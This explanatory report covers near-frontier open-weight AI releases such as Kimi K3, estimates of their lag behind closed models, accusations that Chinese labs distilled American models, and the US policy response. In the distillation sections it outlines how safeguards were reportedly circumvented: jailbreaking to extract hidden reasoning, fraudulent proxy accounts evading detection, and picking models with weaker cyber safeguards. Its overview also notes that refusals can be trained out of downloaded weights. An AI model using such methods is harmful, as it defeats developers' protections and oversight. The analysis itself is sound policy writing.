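# Open-weight releases of near-frontier AI models, the distillation accusations, and how governments have responded

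## Open-weight models, distillation and the release of Kimi K3

A large language model produces text and computer code by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The model acquires its weights through training, which has two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, it learns from very large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it skills and behaviour, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

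The strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights secret and sell access through their own services or authorised providers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or full training code. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The best of these are near-frontier models, whose abilities are within some months of the best publicly available models. American officials and companies say that some of these developers reached this level partly by training on answers taken without permission from American models.

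Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer over the internet. The developer can read or refuse a request, close a customer's account, or change or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer. A hospital can use the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, a company can train it further on its own data (fine-tuning), and a researcher can examine its internal workings. Users can also remove the safeguards against dangerous requests, by training the model not to refuse them and leaving out the filters that block them, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copy.

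Open weights are more like a finished program than its source code. Users can run and modify them but cannot reproduce the training that made them, whereas a programmer with source code can read how a program works and rebuild it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) therefore reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, and treats open weights and open source as ends of a spectrum. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data, fall in between. Almost no model near the frontier meets the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that certifies open-source licences, and found that none supplied the required information about training data.

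Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, a developer sends the teacher many requests, stores the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. A request and its answer together are called an exchange, and accusers measure distillation by the number of exchanges. Some answers include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, which gives the student more to learn from than the final answer alone. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, so an ordinary customer account is enough. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones without objection. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, in which a developer distils a rival's model against its terms of use.

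### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which made K3 the largest open-weight model to date. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. K3 accepts images as well as text and can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which a routing step selects 16 of the network's 896 specialised blocks for each token. Most of the model is therefore idle at any moment, and it costs far less to run than its size suggests.

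Moonshot also claims that changes to the architecture, data and training methods gave Kimi K3 about two and a half times as much ability per unit of computing power as Kimi K2, its model of a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has offered a different explanation for the model's strength, accusing Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

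The published files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is far more than a home computer can hold in working memory, so most people who use K3's open weights still do so through a company that hosts the model. Seven such companies offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Independent hosting was immediately useful because Moonshot could not serve everyone itself. Within days of the launch, it had stopped taking new subscriptions for lack of computing capacity, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported.

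The licence is also strictest on hosting. Kimi K2 used a lightly altered version of the very permissive MIT licence, which only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the business and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve consecutive months. Other companies may build K3 into their own products freely, according to Moonshot's statement on Wallstreetcn's Chinese financial news page *Kimi K3开放日*. Willison points out that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and never "open source".

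K3 also wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while its spring model, Kimi K2.6, had cost $4 per million output tokens. Most outside hosts charged the same for K3 as Moonshot did. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, calculated that an average task in its test suite cost $0.94 with K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Older open-weight models were far cheaper, at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

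In its launch post, Moonshot ranked K3's overall performance behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models that month, and ahead of every other model it had tested. K3 looks stronger in a count of individual benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, and a count of wins doesn't show how large they were.

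Outside testers ranked the models in much the same order. Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. That put K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 51. In Artificial Analysis's test of practical work by AI agents, which uses chess-style ratings, K3 scored 1668, between Opus 4.8 at 1600 and Fable 5 at 1760. K3's factual reliability was weaker. It answered more questions correctly than K2.6 (46% against 33%), but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it does not know the right one, rose from 39% to 51%. K3 came first in the evaluator Arena's popular front-end coding tests, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) focused on this result.

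The largest shortfall was in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together before its weights were released. They gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In their preliminary results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the results compare underlying ability, not what an ordinary customer could get from each model. K3 still did much better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and completed the whole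 network attack in one attempt out of ten.

### Chronology

K3 was one of several releases in quick succession. Release dates given only as a month come from Lambert's timeline unless another source is named.

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes R1, a reasoning model that draws worldwide attention to Chinese open weights.
- **July 2025:** Moonshot publishes Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters.
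- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, an open-weight model of its own.
- **6 November 2025:** Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking, in CAISI's judgement the most capable Chinese model at that date.
- **April 2026:** Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear within about a week, as recorded in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).
- **June 2026:** Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) rates as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.
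- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot launches Kimi K3; the weights follow on 27 July.
- **August 2026:** Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3.
- **23 October 2026:** Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; the weights follow on 4 November.
- **1 December 2026:** Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

### How far open-weight models trail

The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, and that the best American open-weight model trails by about six. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American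 one, was 177 days behind.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights, and it grew by a day with each day that no better open-weight model appeared. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release has not narrowed steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. A lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is in score. On 3 December that model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro. The method counts only public models, and a developer may have reached the same score months earlier with a model it didn't release.

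Other general measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. Four months is roughly the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, however, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, twice Epoch's average for that spring. Part of the difference may come from the choice of model, since Artificial Analysis ranked V4 Pro slightly below two other open-weight models released that month. The rest presumably comes from the choice of tests. This matters for policy because a government that relies on CAISI's figure will think it has twice as much time as one that relies on Epoch's.

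The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Moonshot may have limited its own model's hacking ability, as it says it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

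### The positions and the questions between them

US officials and the leading closed developers say that unauthorised distillation has given some Chinese companies abilities they did not pay to develop. Chinese officials deny it, and Moonshot describes its own releases as a way to spread advanced AI and speed up research. Many American companies that build on open weights oppose restricting them, and some said so in an open letter in July 2026. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American laboratories would hardly lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they feared the competition. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". UK AISI is concerned about safety,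 because the risk of misuse is irreversible once a model with dangerous abilities is public. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against one by September 2026.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much ability a student model can acquire from a teacher model's answers alone, and how much of the Chinese models' progress came that way. If the share is small, stopping distillation would do little to widen the American lead. The parties also disagree about whether unauthorised distillation breaks any law or only a contract. The safety dispute is over marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and models. A lag of a few months matters here because it gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. It is also unclear what any government can do about a file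 that a foreign company has published and that anyone can copy.

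## The accusation made by the US government and American developers

American developers have accused Chinese competitors of unauthorised distillation since early 2025, and the US government began making the same accusation in 2026. Between them, Anthropic and the US security agencies name eight companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, StepFun, Xiaomi and Z.ai (called Zhipu in China). Chinese officials deny the accusation. The main American corporate accusers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete with the accused companies and would gain if customers or governments turned away from Chinese models. They also hold most of the evidence, because developers of closed models keep the records of who sent which requests to their models.

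### Why the accusers object

Anthropic and the security agencies object to developers secretly using distillation on a very large scale to copy a rival's model, not to distillation itself. Building a frontier model takes years of research, many failed experiments and a great deal of computing power, much of which a company can skip by training on the finished model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, argues that competitors can acquire powerful abilities this way with a fraction of the time and money that independent development would take.

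The copying may also improve the student model on tasks well beyond those in the exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that a model's general reasoning ability affects its performance on nearly every task, so a student that learns to reason from Claude also improves at other tasks. The commercial damage is greater if the student's developer gives the model away. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and former State Department adviser on China, compares this to China's conduct in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding, with American companies paying to advance the technology while Chinese companies obtain the results through fraud and take the world market with the help of state support.

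A further objection concerns US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which are meant to protect the American lead. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that these controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Chinese developers have tried to make up for it by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely, and distilling American models. Anthropic argues that distillation also makes the controls look less effective than they are, because observers credit China's rapid progress to clever engineering when much of it depends on abilities taken from American models.

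Anthropic also says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. This seems slightly at odds with the claim that distillation circumvents the controls, but they can both be true if distillation reduces a developer's need for chips without eliminating it.

The accusers' last objection is about safety. The filters that block requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks run on the original developer's service, so a student model doesn't acquire them. Anthropic considers a student unlikely to keep the other safeguards, and warns that authoritarian governments could use such models for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. If the student's developer also publishes its weights, the abilities spread beyond any government's control.

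In September Anthropic went further, saying its own research had found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. If so, a developer can't prevent the transfer of these abilities just by having its model refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic gave no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

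### The first accusations

The suspicions date from autumn 2024, when Microsoft's security team noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, and the two companies blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. OpenAI began raising the issue privately in Washington soon after DeepSeek published R1. On 12 February 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, Taipei Times (2026) reported.

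OpenAI based the charge on what it observed of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. In a memo seen by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, the company said the users of these accounts had developed ways around its access restrictions and reached its models through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from.

In a threat report published the same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English, and called such copying a form of intellectual property theft, Computer Weekly reported. Google suspected a broader group than OpenAI did. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes Google's suspects as companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

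In a February post, Anthropic gave much larger numbers, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three mainly targeted what it considers Claude's most distinctive strengths: reasoning, coding, and using software tools to carry out long tasks.

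Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata (the information that accompanies a request, as opposed to its text) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The more specific evidence differed from company to company:

- **DeepSeek:** Accounts sent requests in coordinated patterns and shared payment methods. Metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company. Some requests asked Claude to grade answers, and others asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored subjects.
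- **Moonshot:** Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The requests came through hundreds of accounts of various types, which made it harder to see that they belonged together.
- **MiniMax:** Besides metadata and infrastructure, the timing of the requests fitted MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

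Links to individual employees are stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern of requests, since many businesses send large numbers of similar requests for ordinary reasons. But the post only describes these links, and outsiders would need the underlying records to check them.

Helen Toner, who researches US-Chinese competition in AI and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American models (Toner, 2026).

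### Anthropic's September figures

In June, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) also reported this accusation. The September report gave the details and said seven Chinese companies had distilled Claude since the February post. Anthropic published counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, assuming the figures for Alibaba and Moonshot cover three full months.

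| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

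The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Ranking the companies by total is misleading because the periods differ so much in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. In those two weeks, DeepSeek also sent Claude about eighty times as many requests as Anthropic had counted in all of DeepSeek's earlier campaign.

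The companies used Claude for several jobs, so the exchanges can't all be counted as training examples. Alibaba came closest to distillation in its simplest form. Anthropic says the company made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, saved the results and used them to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. At its peak, this campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba also used Claude for research, including work on model architecture and on the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

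Zhipu, by contrast, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. It also had Claude grade other models' answers, filter training data and write new tasks. Xiaomi took conversations users had with its MiMo models and reran them through Claude to get better answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one MiMo model, and then extended it, partly to collect such conversations. This suspicion is based only on timing, since most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending.

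Before releasing GLM-5.3, now the leading open-weight model at hacking, Zhipu built a set of hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and wanted a strong American model to solve them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the best model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. If Anthropic's account is right, safeguards on a closed model can hinder the distillation of dangerous skills, but only if every developer with a comparable model has them.

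### Customers' requests passed to Claude

Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers. According to Anthropic, when a customer sent a request to a Kimi or DeepSeek model, the company forwarded it to Claude through a reseller's accounts and presented Claude's answer as its own model's. The company could also keep a copy of the exchange for training, which would give it real users' tasks paired with answers from a stronger model.

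Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The great majority went to Claude Opus. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them. DeepSeek was more selective, forwarding some requests from customers it picked out because they used its models through coding tools made by others, including Anthropic's Claude Code. As far as Anthropic could tell, Xiaomi's users received answers from MiMo, and Xiaomi sent their conversations to Claude only afterwards.

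Forwarding customers' requests exposed their data to an American company. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek contained login details for a Russian government database and material from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests.

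These examples are good evidence that outside customers wrote the requests, since a developer testing its own model would be unlikely to have the passwords to a Russian government database. On their own, they are weaker evidence of who forwarded the requests to Claude, because an intermediary selling access to Kimi or DeepSeek could also have secretly substituted Claude. Anthropic says the two companies forwarded the requests themselves.

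If the claim is true, it also makes some tests of these models less reliable. Someone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's online service may have been testing Claude part of the time. This could not happen with downloaded weights run on the tester's own machines.

### Proxy resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. People there who want it turn to proxy resellers, often called "transfer stations", which sell access to the many accounts they control with American developers. Anthropic says resellers open many of these accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and that they also use login credentials stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to Anthropic's February post. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller replaces it.

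Resellers serve many customers at once, most of whom are presumably not training a model, which makes distillation harder to detect and attribute. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a confirmed link between an account and one company doesn't show that the company sent every request from that account. Anthropic therefore looks at what is requested as well as where requests come from. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for careful data analysis from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data, while a single such request does not.

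Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. A developer can then train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such exchanges from data vendors. Anthropic presumably knows about the purchases because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work.

Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges for training. That is plausible, but the evidence is also consistent with MiniMax simply wanting to profit from reselling American models and having good reason to hide it. Anthropic gives no number of exchanges for SenseTime or MiniMax in September.

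### OpenAI's charge against Moonshot

On 30 September OpenAI accused people working on behalf of Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI, like Anthropic, withholds the full reasoning trace from customers because it would help a competitor reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that made this possible.

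Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the campaign started at a low level on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign completely. OpenAI linked Moonshot to a "core cluster" of the activity but said it was unclear whether the rest was connected.

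OpenAI's case is weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The reported peak volume was also tiny compared with Anthropic's figures, though reasoning traces are more valuable per exchange than ordinary answers. The campaign can have contributed little to Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, eight days before the peak, so any benefit would have gone mostly to later models.

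### The government's accusations

The White House made its first formal accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of the executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He said they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, and used jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) to expose proprietary information, in the passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

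The release of Kimi K3 led to more specific charges. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Strictly speaking, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer places in a model's output to recognise it later. Such a pattern in a Chinese model would be valuable evidence, because outsiders could test for it without anyone's account records. However, Bessent may have been using the word loosely to mean any resemblance between the models.

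According to Fedasiuk's summary, Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the charge in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

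Anthropic's published account supports this only in part. In September, Anthropic said that the campaigns since February had targeted its Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case involved its stronger Fable or Mythos classes. It named Zhipu as the company that tried to distil Fable, and its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus. Anthropic may have given the government unpublished evidence, but the public evidence for the Fable claim consists mainly of the government's own statements.

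The advisory makes the broadest accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work, which is a much stronger claim than that distillation took place. They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation.

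For each company, the agencies list American models and the skills it took from them. In the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot, they do not explain how they traced the requests. They say that DeepSeek distilled the models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those two for later versions of V3, but not for the R1 that it published in January 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models, which anyone may adapt. These details suggest that the agencies' lists mix different periods, and perhaps permitted uses with forbidden ones, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

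### What the accusers ask for

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft. Sharing helps because a reseller can spread its requests over several developers and cloud providers, so each sees only part of the traffic. In February Anthropic called for a coordinated response that would also include cloud companies and policymakers, and renewed its support for chip export controls. It has also improved its detection of distillation, replaced full reasoning traces with summaries, and introduced identity checks for suspicious accounts.

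The security agencies similarly ask American developers to improve detection and share information that would reveal campaigns spread over several services. They also recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This could work even when a developer can't keep a reseller out, but a legitimate customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would receive worse answers without knowing it.

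Some members of Congress want public accusations and penalties. On 22 April, the day before the White House memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would let it impose sanctions on them.

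Fedasiuk supports sanctions for fraud but not for distillation itself. In Fedasiuk's view, the government should punish the use of false identities and systems built to evade detection in order to copy a competitor's product on a large scale. A laboratory that trains on the open internet, or distils a model whose developer allows it, would be a fair competitor however good its models became. Fedasiuk argues that every AI developer distils models, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. Fedasiuk adds that if developers could make their models impossible to distil, two or three leading companies would benefit at the expense of everyone else who builds on their work.

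Fedasiuk proposes four steps:

1. CAISI or another independent body should learn to verify distillation campaigns for itself. So far the evidence has come from the accusers' own investigations, and sanctions on that basis would raise questions of due process.
2. The government should sanction laboratories that it catches running such campaigns. This would not withdraw any published weights, but it could deter future campaigns.
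3. AI services in the United States should have to disclose which model they are built on and where they process users' data.
4. The government and the leading American laboratories should support American open-weight models, for example with computing power for researchers and advance purchases by the Pentagon.

The first step addresses the main weakness in the accusers' case. Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but Anthropic collected and interpreted it itself and competes with those it accuses. The government has published little that outsiders could use to check it.

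The second step is harder to apply to the reseller market that Anthropic describes. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names clearly meets Fedasiuk's standard, but one that buys saved exchanges from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, may not have deceived anyone itself. Fedasiuk would therefore extend the penalties to intermediaries, but accepts that a determined laboratory could still find other intermediaries in third countries. The aim is to make large-scale copying slower and more expensive.

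Fedasiuk also holds the American developers partly responsible because their services remain "embarrassingly porous". In Fedasiuk's view, a company that wants the government to treat its model's answers as a strategic asset should protect them like one, by verifying its customers and watching how they behave. Fedasiuk argues that the government has an interest in protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from theft, but not from competition.

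## The case American companies make against restricting open weights

Like Fedasiuk, many American companies distinguish theft from competition, and they fear that a ban on Chinese models would ignore the distinction. When reports of such a ban circulated in July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups sent a public letter on 22 July, and a group including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir sent another on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A White House official called the reports "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. In their letters, the start-ups explicitly defend access to Chinese models, while the larger companies don't mention China.

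### The open letter of 24 July

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories when it was first published. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They accept that open weights carry risks, such as modified copies that are hard to trace, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

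The signatories also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, a point Willison (2026) highlighted in *Open letters about AI development*. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address unlawful extraction from closed models. A company can therefore sign the letter and still accuse Moonshot of improper distillation, as OpenAI did two months later.

Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX, France's Mistral and Germany's Siemens.

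Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, although its largest investor, Amazon, did (State of AI, *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. In the statement, Anthropic asks the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei called a ban protectionist and ineffective, but disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

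Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company just wants to ban everything that makes such models good. That criticism applies best to the testing requirement, because a mandatory test would presumably block the release of models that failed it. Chip controls, by contrast, would not restrict American open-weight developers.

### The letter from "Little Tech"

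The start-ups wrote as the Little Tech Association, a new group that campaigns for open standards and lower compliance costs for small companies, according to Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power*. The supporters include the privacy company Proton and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The start-ups addressed the letter to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and copied President Trump, according to the Chinese translation in Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026).

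The association says American leadership requires both world-class American open-weight models and continued access to the open models that already exist elsewhere. It proposes five principles:

1. American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication adds substantially more risk than offering the same model as an online service, and that no narrower safeguard would work.
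2. Americans should keep access to existing open models. Stronger safeguards, such as customer checks and usage logs, should apply to companies that host the largest models.
3. Federal agencies may set stricter rules for models from adversary countries in government, national security and critical infrastructure. Ordinary businesses that run public weights inside the United States should not face those rules if no foreign party has control, remote access or a view of the data.
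4. The government should act against model theft, fraudulent credentials and large-scale extraction without consent, and concentrate on conduct it can observe and attribute.
5. Every control should have a stated aim, a way to measure its effect and a date for review.

The association's director, Harry Godfrey, summed this up as "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". The start-ups accept much regulation, including action against the fraud that Anthropic describes. They object mainly to rules based only on a model's country of origin.

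### Price and competition

Most start-ups can't afford to train a large model, so they either pay a closed developer for each request or build on open weights. The Little Tech Association argues that a ban would be a tax on intelligence that foreign competitors would not pay. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle and a member of the association, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and the rest would have to buy from Anthropic. The 24 July signatories argue that a business can use an expensive frontier model for its hardest problems and cheaper, specialised models for everything else.

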